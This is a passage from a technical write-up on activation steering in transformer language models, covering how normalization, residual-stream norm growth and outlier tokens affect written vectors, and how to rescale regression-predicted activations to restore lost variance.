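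This estimate treats the later writes as fixed, but strictly only the first one is. By the second sublayer the two sums point in different directions, so that sublayer receives different inputs and may produce different outputs. Writes also aren't always orthogonal to the state. Figliolia and Millidge note that a layer's output often correlates with its input, especially early in training. A write parallel to the state changes the state's length but not its direction.

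Later layers cannot compensate for a short state by writing less onto it, because normalization has removed the state's length from their input. Figliolia and Millidge explain that a layer can learn to match the typical length of the residual stream but not the length at a particular token, so it writes too large a vector where the state is unusually short. Research on training deep networks mostly concerns the opposite problem, in which a long residual stream swamps the output of deep layers. *SiameseNorm* (2026), for example, calls this "dilution".

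Figliolia and Millidge's architecture multiplies each layer's output by the current length of the state. Halving a state in such a network would halve every later write and leave all the directions unchanged. The simplest version trained unstably, so they also removed the part of each output parallel to the state. The resulting models outperformed ordinary transformers, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. Ordinary transformers lack this scaling, so a short replacement vector loses influence with depth.

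Attention at other tokens also receives the replaced state through the normalization, so the first attention sublayer after the replacement gets it at the usual scale, however short it is. A short replacement should do the least harm when the layers that use it come soon after the layer where the experimenter wrote it.

### Normalization and the missing deviation

Normalization multiplies the average and the shrunken deviation in a predicted activation by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio as it was. Take the earlier example, with an average of length 60 and a typical deviation of length 80, and suppose that the two are perpendicular:

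| State | Average | Deviation | Total length | Deviation's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 60 | 80 | 100 | 64% |
| Prediction, R² = 0.64 | 60 | 64 | 88 | 53% |
| Same prediction, rescaled to 100 | 68 | 73 | 100 | 53% |
| Prediction, R² = 0.09 | 60 | 24 | 65 | 14% |
| Same prediction, rescaled to 100 | 93 | 37 | 100 | 14% |

With the poorer map, the next sublayer receives something close to the average activation. The prediction lies 22 degrees from the average direction, while the real activation lies 53 degrees from it. The deviation from the average contains everything that distinguishes one text from another, and the normalization can't restore its share of the vector.

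Rescaling the whole state before writing it helps only with dilution. If orthogonal writes of combined length 100 follow, the deviation makes up 32% of the squared length for a real activation. For a prediction from the better map in the table, it makes up 23% without rescaling and 27% with it. Closing the remaining gap would require stretching the deviation separately from the average.

### Addition

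Let the state $h$ have length $H$, and let the added vector, including its steering coefficient, have length $L$ and make an angle $\varphi$ with $h$. The added vector has a part $L\cos\varphi$ along $h$ and a part $L\sin\varphi$ across it. The sum therefore extends $H+L\cos\varphi$ in the old direction and $L\sin\varphi$ across it, so the state turns by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta=\frac{L\sin\varphi}{H+L\cos\varphi}.$$

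For an orthogonal vector this reduces to $\tan\theta=L/H$. A vector of length 20 turns a state of length 100 by 11.3 degrees. If the regression has shrunk the vector to length 8, the turn is only 4.6 degrees. For small angles the turn is nearly proportional to the vector's length, so a vector that has lost 60% of its length turns the state about 60% less.

Normalization does not correct the shrinkage here because it acts on the sum. In the example, it removes the 2% that the longer vector added to the state's length but keeps the difference between 11.3 and 4.6 degrees. Norm shrinkage is therefore more serious for addition than for replacement, at least for the next sublayer. It is also easier to correct, because multiplying the shortened vector by 2.5 gives exactly the state that the full-length vector would have produced, if its direction is right.

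How far a state turns depends just as much on its own length. The vector of length 20 turns a state of length 50 by 21.8 degrees and a state of length 200 by 5.7 degrees, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect at one layer or token and a weak one at another. Sadeghi and Becker's rule avoids this by making the added length proportional to the state's. With a coefficient of 0.1, an orthogonal vector turns every state by 5.7 degrees.

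Only the component of the written vector perpendicular to the state turns the state directly. At 60 degrees to the state, a vector of length 20 turns a state of length 100 by 9.0 degrees. At 120 degrees, the same vector turns it by 10.9 degrees because it also shortens the state's component along its original direction. Adding a whole predicted activation instead of a displacement wastes length, since much of the average activation it contains is already parallel to the state.

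### Why larger coefficients stop helping

Since $\theta=\arctan(L/H)$ for an orthogonal vector, the turn can approach 90 degrees but never reach it:

| Length added to a state of length 100 | Turn | Original state's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11° | 96% |
| 100 | 45° | 50% |
| 200 | 63° | 20% |
| 400 | 76° | 6% |

Adding length to the vector turns the state at a rate of $H/(H^2+L^2)$ per unit, where $H$ is the length of the state and $L$ is the length of the added vector. When the added vector is twice as long as the state, another unit turns the state only a fifth as much as the first unit did. By then, most of the original state's share of the normalized vector is gone, along with the information it carried about the prompt.

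Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, extend the argument to the whole network. They write the steered model's final scores for the next token as

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(h+a v+R(a)\big)W^\top,$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $R(a)$ collects all the later layers' responses to the steering. Each of those layers reads a normalized input, so $R(a)$ stays bounded however large $a$ becomes. The term $av$ has no such bound and eventually outweighs everything else, and the scores approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$, or $\mathrm{LN}(-v)W^\top$ for large negative coefficients. Neither limit depends on the prompt. The proof assumes a nonzero vector added at every token position and a pre-norm transformer.

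Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models and found that error on ordinary web text first rose with the coefficient and then levelled off, as they had predicted. With a vector for joy and a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Those words fit the concept, but a model that favours them after every prompt is no longer very useful.

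As the coefficient grows, the normalized output approaches a limit that depends only on the vector's direction. A shortened vector therefore has the same limit as the full-length one but needs a larger coefficient to get equally close. If the vector's direction is wrong, raising the coefficient moves the output towards a different limit.

### Models that normalize somewhere else

The argument about replacement relies on the sublayer reading a normalized input. OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how its developers moved the normalization from each sublayer's input to its output to make training more stable:

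$$h_{\text{new}} = h+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(F(h)).$$

Here $F$ reads the raw state, so the length of a replaced vector can immediately affect its output. OLMo 2 applies a separate RMSNorm to the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how strongly each token draws on the others, so the attention weights stay nearly the same when the state shrinks. But the content attention copies is proportional to the state's length. A replaced state at 70% of its proper length contributes 70% of what it should to the sum at another token, and normalizing the sum afterwards does not restore its share. The feed-forward network is nonlinear, so a shorter input may change even the direction of its output. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 keeps this arrangement.

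Other models normalize both ends of the sublayer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives Gemma 2 as an example, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same structure in a more recent model:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h+\mathrm{RMSNorm}_2\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_1(h))\big).$$

In these models, as in pre-norm, the length of the residual state does not affect a sublayer's input. The second normalization, through its learned gain, largely fixes the length of the vector the sublayer writes. Dilution still occurs because neither normalization adjusts that vector's length to the length of the state it is added to.

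### Separating angle from norm by experiment

An ordinary addition changes both the direction and the length of the state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, varied the two separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one truthfulness dataset, two sentiment datasets and one toxicity dataset. For each dataset, they built a unit steering vector $s$ from 256 pairs of contrasting texts. They changed the state at every token, three quarters of the way through the model.

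They first tested whether information about a concept lies in an activation's direction or its length. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the concept from the raw activation, the activation scaled to length one, or the length alone. Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every combination of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For sentiment in the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, for instance, the three accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. The evidence is weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, where even the raw activation gave only 57.6%. Overall, the result fits the architecture, since a sublayer that reads normalized inputs could make little use of a concept stored in the length.

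The steering experiments set the cosine between the steered state and $s$ to a chosen value $\gamma$. With $q$ for the unit vector along the part of the original state perpendicular to $s$, the steered state is

$$y=\beta H\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,q\right).$$

At $\beta=1$ the state keeps its old length $H$. Changing $\beta$ changes only the length, so the next sublayer reads the same input for every $\beta$, and any difference in the output must come through the skip connection. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the damage to the model by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. These are the average perplexities relative to the unsteered model:

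| $\gamma$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1.0$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Length hardly mattered for gentle steering. A state 10% too short had 23% higher perplexity than one of the original length at $\gamma=0.5$, and 73% higher at $\gamma=0.7$. The concept scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the values of $\beta$. A longer state was clearly better at $\gamma=0.7$, but perplexity still rose 84-fold, which left the model unusable, and the concept scores were lower than at $\gamma=0.5$.

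They also compared the length-preserving version with ordinary addition, choosing the coefficient separately for each token to reach the same $\gamma$. Addition leaves the part of the state perpendicular to $s$ unchanged, so the state's length has to grow. If the original state is orthogonal to $s$, its length grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or 1.40 at $\gamma=0.7$. In the same case, the length-preserving version shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its size. At high $\gamma$, addition usually did much less damage to perplexity and to accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

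Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state's length reflects how much information it can hold, so that a strongly steered state needs extra length to keep the rest of its content. A more mechanical explanation is dilution. Strong steering gives later layers unusual inputs, which makes their outputs less reliable. Those outputs are sized for states of normal length, so they do less harm to a longer state. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

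In one comparison, restoring each state's original length after adding the same vector at every token made little difference, even though this too changes length and not direction. The turning-angle formula suggests a possible reason. Adding a fixed vector hardly turns a very long state, such as the one at the first token in Llama and Qwen models, whereas setting the same $\gamma$ at every token turns that state as far as any other.

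A further test kept the state's length and its cosine with $s$ fixed and turned the perpendicular part of the state by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when the turn was towards directions in which activations vary most. An error in the rest of the state's direction therefore raises perplexity even when the state's length and alignment with the concept are correct.

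## How activation length changes with layer, token and model

How far an added vector rotates a state depends on the state's length, which can differ several-fold between layers of one model and by a factor of hundreds between tokens or between models.

### Growth in GPT-2 XL

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They recorded the norm (length) of the residual stream at every layer and token except the first token, which behaved differently. On a logarithmic scale the norms rose in nearly a straight line from layer 5 to layer 41, so each layer multiplied the norm by about 1.045. That growth compounds to roughly eightfold over 48 layers, or fivefold over the 36 layers where they fitted the line. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential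 growth. The smallest GPT-2 models grew faster than exponentially, and in some EleutherAI models the norm fell near the end.

Sublayers receive a normalized state, so a longer state does not by itself make their outputs longer. Heimersheim and Turner considered two reasons the outputs could still grow with the state: later layers might have larger weights, or some property that survives normalization, such as the number of features present, might increase the output. They tested this by feeding random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward sublayer of every layer. Between layers 30 and 43 the outputs grew at the same 4.5% per layer, so the weights produce at least part of the growth. The attention weights also grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. But the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real activations did, and the norms of the individual feed-forward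 matrices did not grow at the expected rate.

The favoured explanation for why activations grow across layers is that old features are hard to cancel and easy to overshadow. To delete a feature, a layer must write its exact negative, but normalization removes information about the feature's length in the raw stream. Writing each new feature 4.5% larger makes the old ones fade and doesn't require knowing their length.

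A write to the residual stream at right angles to the current state must be 30% as long as the state to lengthen it by 4.5%, while a parallel write need only be 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated writes of the observed size would produce much less growth than they saw, so the writes must point partly in the direction of the existing state.

### Objections and other explanations

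One commenter objected that the weight measurements describe how the norm grows, while the overshadowing account tries to explain why it grows, and that little connects the two. Heimersheim agreed that they had only a guess about why. Another commenter thought exponential growth need not serve a purpose, since signals passing through many layers tend to grow or shrink exponentially, as gradients do in training. Heimersheim replied that pre-norm models largely avoid the gradient problem.

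Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, seemed at first to suggest that the growth in activation length serves a purpose, because a model would learn exponentially larger weights despite the penalty only if they helped. The post's later correction weakens that argument because training often exempts the gains of the normalization layers from weight decay, so a model can use them to enlarge its writes without penalty.

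Later explanations also involve the gains. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) assumes that writes are independent and have length 1. After $L$ writes, the state has a typical length of $\sqrt L$, so the next layer must write a vector about that long to overwrite it. The paper suggests that the gains supply the extra length. *LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that growing norms and rotating gains together encode a layer's depth, much as other parts of a transformer encode a token's position. These accounts are compatible with one another and with overshadowing, and a rising norm is not enough evidence to distinguish them.

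### Whether current models follow the pattern

Norms still grow with depth in current models, but a single exponential rate often describes this growth badly. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that while Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters reasoned, the norm stayed fairly stable over the first three quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. Extrapolating a growth rate from one part of a Qwen3 model to another would therefore be unsafe. Growth is also uneven in GPT-2 small and medium, where *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that training concentrates it in the final blocks.

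In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the norm of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly across layers, while the sublayers' outputs grew more slowly. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. This drop may not have slowed the norm's growth proportionally, because the outputs also changed direction, from pointing against the residual stream in much of the first half to pointing along it in the second.

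The clearest claim of exponential growth in a recent model has a problem. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B and 941.86 at layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers. No growth rate can be read from those figures until someone identifies the model or the layer numbering. The paper derives exponential growth from the formula

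$$\|h_{l+1}\| \approx \|h_l\|\sqrt{1+\frac{\|F_l\|^2}{\|h_l\|^2}},$$

where $F_l$ is the layer's output. This gives a constant rate only if $\|F_l\|$ grows in proportion to $\|h_l\|$, which is the very thing that needs explaining.

Normalizing a sublayer's output, as Gemma and OLMo 2 do, removes the main route to exponential growth. *Peri-LN* (2025) studies the version that normalizes both input and output. If each normalized output has about the same variance and is roughly uncorrelated with the state, the state's variance rises by a constant amount per layer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves more generally that, in the same design, the average size of the coordinates grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically, whereas pre-norm models have no such bound.

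Suppose a state starts at length 100 and each of thirty layers adds a vector of length 5. If every vector points in the same direction as the state, the state's length reaches 250. If the vectors are at right angles to the state and to one another, it reaches only 104. If the length instead grew by 5% per layer, it would reach 432. Real models can exceed the first two figures because the output normalization has a learned gain that may be larger in later layers. Figliolia and Millidge's architecture restrains growth much more strongly, and in one configuration they report a residual norm about 120 times smaller than in the ordinary transformer.

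### What growth does to a written vector

A vector of length 5 added to a state of length 100 is 5% as long as the state. If the state grows by 5% per layer, its length after thirty layers is 432, and the same vector is about 1.2% as long, provided no layer has cancelled or amplified it. If the vector is at right angles to the state, it would turn the state by 2.9 degrees at first and by 0.7 degrees after thirty layers. A vector added at the later layer would need a length of about 22 to be 5% as long as the state.

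This fading applies to the original write. Later layers also read the vector and write responses to it at their own, larger scale. An early write can therefore strongly affect the output even after its own share has become tiny.

The effective layer horizon measures how quickly a layer's direct influence on later layers fades. It is the smallest $k$ for which a model works about as well when each layer reads only the outputs of the previous $k$ layers. With a very short horizon, GPT-2 XL's prediction loss rises from 3.1 to nearly 9. Most of the recovery comes as the horizon lengthens from about 10 layers to 25. Part of that recovery is automatic, because with a horizon of 25 the first 25 layers still read everything they normally would. The result suggests that a layer's output matters less and less to layers further on, but it does not identify a sharp cutoff.

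A predicted activation written at an earlier prompt token in the second half of the model may have no visible effect, even if its length and direction are right. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much later layers' computations changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, although it did affect the prediction at the current token. In the 8B model, they also replaced individual tokens' states with an average activation, which is what a regression with an R² of 0 would predict. On an arithmetic problem, this mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards.

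### A few tokens are far longer than the rest

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream become enormous at a few tokens, usually including the first. Researchers call these massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in each model, layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. The affected token's norm peaks sharply at that layer in Qwen3, but keeps rising after the corresponding layer in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

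Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared the first token's norm with that of other tokens in sixteen models. These are the largest ratios they found at any layer:

| Model | First token's norm relative to other tokens | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 times | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 203 times | 2 |
| Pythia, five sizes | 10 to 42 times | 3 to 9 |
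| Gemma 3 12B | 11 times | 7 |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 3.4 to 5.7 times | 7 to 22 |
| OLMo 2, three sizes | 1.5 to 2.7 times | 1 to 9 |

Output normalization may help keep the ratio low. OLMo 2 uses it, and when Gahtan and colleagues trained small Gemma-style models without it, the first token's norm spiked. It doesn't prevent outliers altogether, since Gemma 3 12B also normalizes its outputs and still has them.

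One such token can distort the average length. If the first state in a 128-token text has length 310 and the others have length 1, the mean length is 3.4 and the root mean square is 27, but the median is 1. Rescaling a predicted vector to the mean would make it more than three times too long for 127 of the 128 positions.

The first token can also distort the regression. If its state is nearly the same in every text, a map that only distinguishes first tokens from all others has an R² above 0.998 in this example, even if it predicts nothing about the other 127 tokens. Gahtan and colleagues saw a related distortion in a measure of how similar a model's states are across layers. For Gemma 3 12B, averaging over all tokens put the measure 17% above their reference value, and reading only the second token put it 42% below.

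Norms vary much less when the layer and the kind of token are fixed. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer texts in eight models and divided their standard deviation by their mean. In later layers this ratio was at most 14.6% in any model and at most 8.5% in the paper's four main models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) used 40 prompts per model and found that, across instruction-tuned models, the ratio falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so wider models have more uniform norms. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more in most layers of Gemma. A single target length is therefore often reasonable for one layer and one kind of token, but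 less so in Gemma.

### Scale differs between models

Activation variance can differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured the variance within each class, such as positive reviews, at the last token of their concept texts and averaged it over dimensions. It was about 0.01 at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000, depending on the concept, at layer 21 of Gemma 3 12B.

Multiplying these variances by the number of dimensions and taking the square root gives an activation's typical distance from its class average. This distance is about 6.4 units in Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, and between 3,900 and 5,200 units in Gemma, which has 3,840. A vector of length 6.4 is therefore as long as a typical deviation in Llama but less than 0.2% as long as one in Gemma. A ridge penalty chosen for one model also will not suit the other, because its effect depends on its size relative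 to the variances, which differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the residual norm grows with model size and warns against comparing raw steering coefficients across models. The Gemma model here has only about 1.5 times as many parameters as the Llama model, so size can't explain most of the gap between their norms. Output normalization limits how fast the norm can grow, but the learned gains and the embeddings set the scale, so a model that uses it can still have large activations.

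A raw coefficient can also look large but be small relative to the activation. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, stopped Gemma 2 2B from wrapping its JSON output in code-formatting marks by adding a vector of length 3.5 at layers 20 to 25. They report that this is 0.6% of the activation norm, which implies an activation about 580 units long. In the Llama model above, the same 3.5 units would be more than half a typical deviation.

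### What to measure before writing

The useful measurement is the distribution of norms at the exact point where the predicted vector will enter the model. A label such as "layer 14" does not identify that point, because papers count layers from 0 or 1 and may read the stream before or after a sublayer. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by specifying that it reads the output of each sampled block, before the final normalization, and that layer 0 is the embedding. TransformerLens, the library Heimersheim and Turner used, can also change the measured norms, because by default it rewrites a model's weights so that each residual-stream vector averages to zero across its coordinates. This rewriting does not change the model's output.

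Norms should be measured on texts and at positions that match the vector's intended use, such as paragraph breaks or the last token of a prompt. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* records every position but reports the last token separately from the total over all positions.

For each layer and kind of position, the median gives a typical length that a few outliers barely affect, and the 5th and 95th percentiles show whether a single length is adequate. To scale a displacement, the experimenter also needs the typical deviation from the average activation, because massive activations can make up most of the norm while varying little between texts. Listing outlier tokens separately, with their positions and norms, lets the experimenter skip them or give them their own length.

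## Ways to restore the lost length and what each costs

An experimenter who has measured real activations where the predicted vectors will be written into the residual stream can stretch those vectors until they vary as much as the real ones. Some corrections restore only the typical length, while others restore the spread along every direction. After an ordinary least-squares fit, any such correction raises the squared error on the fitting data, because the fit already minimized it.

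### One factor for every direction

The simplest correction multiplies the whole prediction by a number:

$$\tilde y = c\,\hat y .$$

Multiplying every predicted activation by the same constant $c$ keeps its direction. In the running example, where the average has length 60, a typical deviation has length 80 and R² is 0.64, $c$ is 1.14. As the earlier table shows, this scaling makes the average too long and leaves the deviation too short.

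Enlarging the deviation alone avoids both problems:

$$\tilde y=\bar y+k(\hat y-\bar y),\qquad k=\frac{\text{typical deviation of real activations}}{\text{typical deviation of predictions}} .$$

Multiplying $M$ by $k$ and changing the offset to $\bar y-kM\bar x$ scales each prediction's deviation from $\bar y$ by $k$. The average prediction stays at $\bar y$, and each deviation keeps its direction. For a least-squares map on its own fitting data, the length identity gives $k=1/R$, which is 1.25 in the example.

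For a displacement, the average cancels, so the two formulas differ only in their scaling factor. The correct factor is 1.25. A factor of 1.14 is too small because it comes from the lengths of vectors that include the average.

### The cost in squared error

The error of a stretched prediction is

$$y-\tilde y = e-(k-1)(\hat y-\bar y).$$

The two terms on the right are orthogonal over the fitting data, so their mean squares add up. In units of the target variance, the total is

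$$(1-R^2)+(k-1)^2R^2 .$$

At $k=1/R$ the second term is $(1-R)^2$, and the sum simplifies to $2(1-R)$:

| R² | Factor $1/R$ | Error before stretching | Error after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 3.16 | 0.90 | 1.37 |

Stretching the prediction multiplies its squared error by $2/(1+R)$, so the error never doubles. A predictor that always returns the average has an error of 1. When R² is below 0.25, the stretched prediction does worse than that. Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an R² as low as 0.13 on the texts that carried the concepts. If the same formula held there, stretching would raise the error to about 1.28.

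The error added by stretching is proportional to $(k-1)^2$, so closing half of the gap in length adds only a quarter as much error as closing all of it. At an R² of 0.64, a factor of 1.125 brings the deviations to 90% of their proper length and raises the error from 0.36 to 0.37.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) proved a general version of this result in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*. They study image restoration, where the estimate with the least squared error tends to differ statistically from natural images. Mixing that estimate, in any proportion, with one that fully matches the statistics of natural images gives the smallest error possible for that degree of match. They tested this by sharpening low-resolution photographs, mixing the outputs of one network with low error and another with realistic output. The mixtures came closer to the theoretical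 limit than the twelve algorithms in the comparison.

### Why a worse fit can steer better

At low R², squared error is a poor measure of how well a prediction will steer. A map that always returns the average has a squared error of 1, as a fraction of the target's variance, but it cannot steer because the difference between any two of its predictions is zero. A prediction with an R² of 0.1, stretched to restore its length, has a larger error of 1.37 but still points partly in the right direction.

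Suppose the real deviation has length 1. At an R² of 0.1, the typical prediction has length 0.32, with a component of 0.10 along the real deviation and 0.30 at right angles to it. Stretching the prediction to length 1 more than triples both the useful component, to 0.32, and the useless one, to 0.95.

The value of that trade depends on how strongly the later layers respond to the useless part of the vector, and the regression does not measure that response. A steering vector averaged over many texts should contain less of the useless part.

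### The objection from climate research

Climate researchers have argued about this correction for decades. They use regression to estimate local weather from large-scale conditions such as air pressure, and the estimates vary less than the weather does. Multiplying the estimates by the factor $k$ is called "inflation". Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, objected that inflation assumes large-scale conditions explain all local variation. But two very similar large-scale situations can produce markedly different rainfall, and multiplying the predictions doesn't help tell them apart. He also showed that inflation increases the squared error, by the same $(1-R)^2$ as above.

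Von Storch recommended adding random noise with the missing variance instead of stretching the prediction. This avoids attributing the unexplained variance to the predictors, but the noise is unrelated to the real deviation, so the squared error doubles to $2(1-R^2)$. At an R² of 0.64, that is 0.72, compared with 0.40 for stretching. Noise makes sense in a simulation of landslides, which needs rainfall with realistic extremes, but in a steering vector it would mostly push the state in random directions.

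Maraun (2014), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"*, tested inflation on 100,000 simulated cases. The task was to forecast whether a value would exceed the 95th percentile, and a score of 0 meant no better than using the long-run frequency:

| Correlation with the predictor | Plain regression | Inflated regression | Regression used to give probabilities |
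|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation did the most harm where the correlation was low, which is also where it stretches predictions the most. The inflated predictions included more extreme values, many of which did not occur.

Maraun's point about trends matters more for steering. If the regression already predicts a warming trend correctly, inflation multiplies the trend by $k$ and makes it wrong. The same can happen to a concept's displacement. In the earlier example, a concept moves activations 6 units along a direction with an R² of 0.1. If the source encodes the concept perfectly, the mapped displacement may already be 6 units long, and multiplying it by that direction's factor of 3.16 stretches it to 19 units.

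If the source predicts the concept no better than it predicts other variation in that direction, the mapped displacement is only 0.6 units. The same factor raises it only to 1.9, so matching the spread of predictions doesn't ensure that a steering vector has the right length. Restoring all 6 units would take a factor of $1/R^2$, or 10, but predictions for individual texts would then vary far too much, and their mean squared error would be $(1-R^2)/R^2$, or 9, times the target variance.

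Glahn (2016), in *Comment on "Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling"*, defends inflation. He agrees that probability forecasts would be excellent if users accepted them, but says many users need a single value. He argues that inflation can then be one successful way to forecast rarer events, though he does not claim it is the best. Steering is similar because the experimenter has to write one particular vector. The experimenter can also try several lengths and look at the output, so the stretched length only needs to be a reasonable starting point.

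### A separate factor for each coordinate

A single factor cannot correct shrinkage that differs between directions. The next step is to give every coordinate its own mean and spread:

$$\tilde y_j=m_j+\frac{\sigma_j}{\hat\sigma_j}\,(\hat y_j-\hat m_j),$$

where $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of real activations in coordinate $j$, and $\hat m_j$ and $\hat\sigma_j$ are those of the predictions.

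Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, discuss this formula for a different purpose, moving real activations from one group to another, for example from toxic to non-toxic text. They note that the usual steering vector is the special case in which both groups have the same spread. In Gemma 2 2B the spreads differed.

Linear-AcT estimates the factor by sorting both groups' values in a coordinate, pairing them in order, and fitting a line by least squares. The sorting is essential if the first group consists of predictions, because a line fitted to unsorted pairs of least-squares predictions and their real values has a slope of 1 and corrects nothing. Even with sorting, the slope is $\sigma_j/\hat\sigma_j$ times the correlation between the two sorted lists, so a little shrinkage remains unless the two distributions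 have the same shape.

The earlier example with a wide and a narrow direction shows the effect of separate factors, if the two directions are also the coordinates. The total target variance is 100:

| Correction | Spread in wide direction | Spread in narrow direction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 32% | 18.0 |
| One factor | 105% | 35% | 18.9 |
| Separate factors | 100% | 100% | 22.9 |

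Scaling both directions by the same factor stretches the wide direction too far and restores little of the narrow direction's lost length. Using a separate factor for each direction restores the length of both, but most of the added error comes from the narrow direction, where the map predicts badly.

Scaling each direction by its own factor also rotates a displacement, which a single factor cannot do. In the earlier example, a displacement with 5 units in each direction shrank to 4.5 and 0.5, which put it at 6 degrees to the wide direction instead of 45. Dividing each component by its direction's $R$ gives 4.7 and 1.6, at 18 degrees. This corrects only part of the rotation, for the same reason that dividing by $R$ recovered only part of the 6-unit displacement.

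The result depends on the coordinate axes. If the wide and narrow directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate has a target variance of 50 and a predicted variance of 41. Both coordinates then get the same factor, 1.10, so the correction is no better than a single factor.

Rodríguez and colleagues reduced toxic output by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma 2 2B and 4.3 in Llama 3 8B. They also let the user choose how much of the map to apply, from 0 to 1, and when suppressing a behaviour they did not change values outside the range seen in fitting. Leaving such values unchanged would be useful for predictions too, since multiplying an unusual value by a large factor makes it more unusual.

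*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, argues that fitting such maps one layer at a time ignores their effects on later layers. They train the scales and shifts of all layers together. One version adds a penalty that pulls most scales to 1 and most shifts to 0, and also pulls the rest towards those values. The usual remedy is to refit the rest without the penalty, much as Bal refitted autoencoder weights, but they saw no improvement in steering when they tried it.

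### Matching the full covariance

To correct every direction regardless of the axes, the map has to use the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of real activations and $\hat\Sigma$ that of the predictions. The correction is

$$\tilde y=\bar y+T(\hat y-\bar y),\qquad T=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

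The corrected predictions have exactly the mean and covariance of real activations. Many matrices would do this, because some rotations of the predictions leave their covariance unchanged. $T$ is the one that moves the predictions the smallest mean squared distance. It comes from optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least movement.

The simpler corrections are special cases. If each distribution has the same spread in every direction, $T$ is a single factor, and if their covariances are equal, only a shift remains, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) shows. A single factor is also correct when predictions have the same R² in every direction, because $\hat\Sigma$ is then $R^2\Sigma$ and $T$ is $1/R$ times the identity matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in both distributions, $T$ gives each coordinate its own factor.

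The added error is the mean squared distance that $T$ moves the predictions. Freirich and colleagues prove that restoring the full distribution with the least added error at most doubles the minimum error. Adding the right noise, which amounts to drawing a random activation from those compatible with the source, always doubles the minimum error. Stretching adds less error than noise except when the map predicts some directions perfectly and the others not at all. One example is the map in the first section that reproduces three quarters of the variance and misses the rest. Its predictions have no variance to stretch in the missing quarter, so only noise can restore it, and the error doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

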